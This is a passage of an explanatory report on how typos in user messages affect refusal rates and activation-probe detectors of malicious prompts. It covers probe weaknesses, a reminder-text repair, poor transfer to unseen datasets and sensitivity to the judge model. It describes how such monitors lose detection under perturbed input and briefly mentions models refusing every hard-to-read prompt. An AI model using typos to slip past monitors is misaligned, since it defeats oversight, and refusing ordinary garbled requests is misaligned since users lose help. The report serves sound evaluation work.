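| All tokens, keeping the strongest signals | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging over the whole message dilutes a few local errors, but it doesn't help when errors are everywhere, where a probe that can give damaged tokens less weight does better. A larger classifier at the last token lost 12.5 points, about the same as the linear probe, so the weakness comes from using only the last token as input.

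#### Taking the measurement later

In the most effective repair, David and colleagues added a fixed, general reminder to answer carefully (about 30 tokens) after the user's message and trained the probe on the activations at the end of the reminder. The software then discards the reminder so that it doesn't affect the model's answer. With this method, typos lowered the probe's true-positive rate only from 99.3% to 98.7%. Training the original probe on messages with typos helped less, leaving a loss of 3.7 points.

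This repair may work less well on unfamiliar messages. When David and colleagues tested probes on datasets left out of training, the ordinary probe caught only 38.9% of malicious messages at a false-positive rate of 1%, even without typos, while the probe with the added text caught 47.2%. Typos lowered detection by 3.5 points for the ordinary probe and 4.5 for the repaired one, so the repair improved detection but didn't reduce the loss from typos. For this probe, unfamiliar data was a much bigger problem than typos, though these averages come from only seven datasets with very different results.

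The detection tests also covered only one model, with 8 billion parameters. Larger models might differ, but only the company that runs a closed model can test a detection probe on it. The method needs access to internal activations, which commercial interfaces don't provide, as Lee and Lee note about their own probe for detecting Korean typos.

### What can a perturbed safety score add?

A safety score on clean prompts measures how a model responds to one carefully typed wording of each request. It doesn't measure how many of the model's decisions a typo would change, or whether a monitor that works on clean text still works on ordinary messages. David and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 40% of user messages contain typos or grammatical errors, so clean prompts leave out a large part of normal use.

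*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, treats the possibility that formatting changes safety scores as a concern to test rather than an established effect. It recommends that researchers publish their exact prompt template and settings, the number of variants and the rule for combining the results. The experiments on rewording give good reason to follow this advice, but there is still little evidence on how ordinary typos affect refusals.

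A safety score on perturbed prompts is most useful when testers report refusals that became answers separately from answers that became refusals. The test should include harmless requests, because a model that refuses every hard-to-read prompt would look safer while becoming less useful. Testers should also run the clean prompts several times.

A refusal rate can also rise because the model no longer understands the request. Under the heavy damage in David and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B misread the intent of 16% of harmless prompts. A model that misreads a harmful request may give a harmless but irrelevant answer, which a safety test would count as a success. Checking whether the model understood the request distinguishes these answers from real refusals.

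The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on the instructions given to the judge model. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% as these instructions varied. Changes in surface wording alone made a difference of up to 20.1 percentage points. A tester should therefore use the same judge and instructions for clean and perturbed prompts, and show the judge the clean request in both cases so that typos don't affect its verdict.

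The most informative result for a detector is its true-positive rate at the false-positive rate the operator plans to use, measured on both clean and perturbed messages from datasets the detector hasn't seen. A developer can then tell whether typos or unfamiliar data cause more of the missed detections.

If a model gives no unsafe answers to 370 requests, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be about 1%, and adding misspelled copies of the same requests would do little to reduce that uncertainty.
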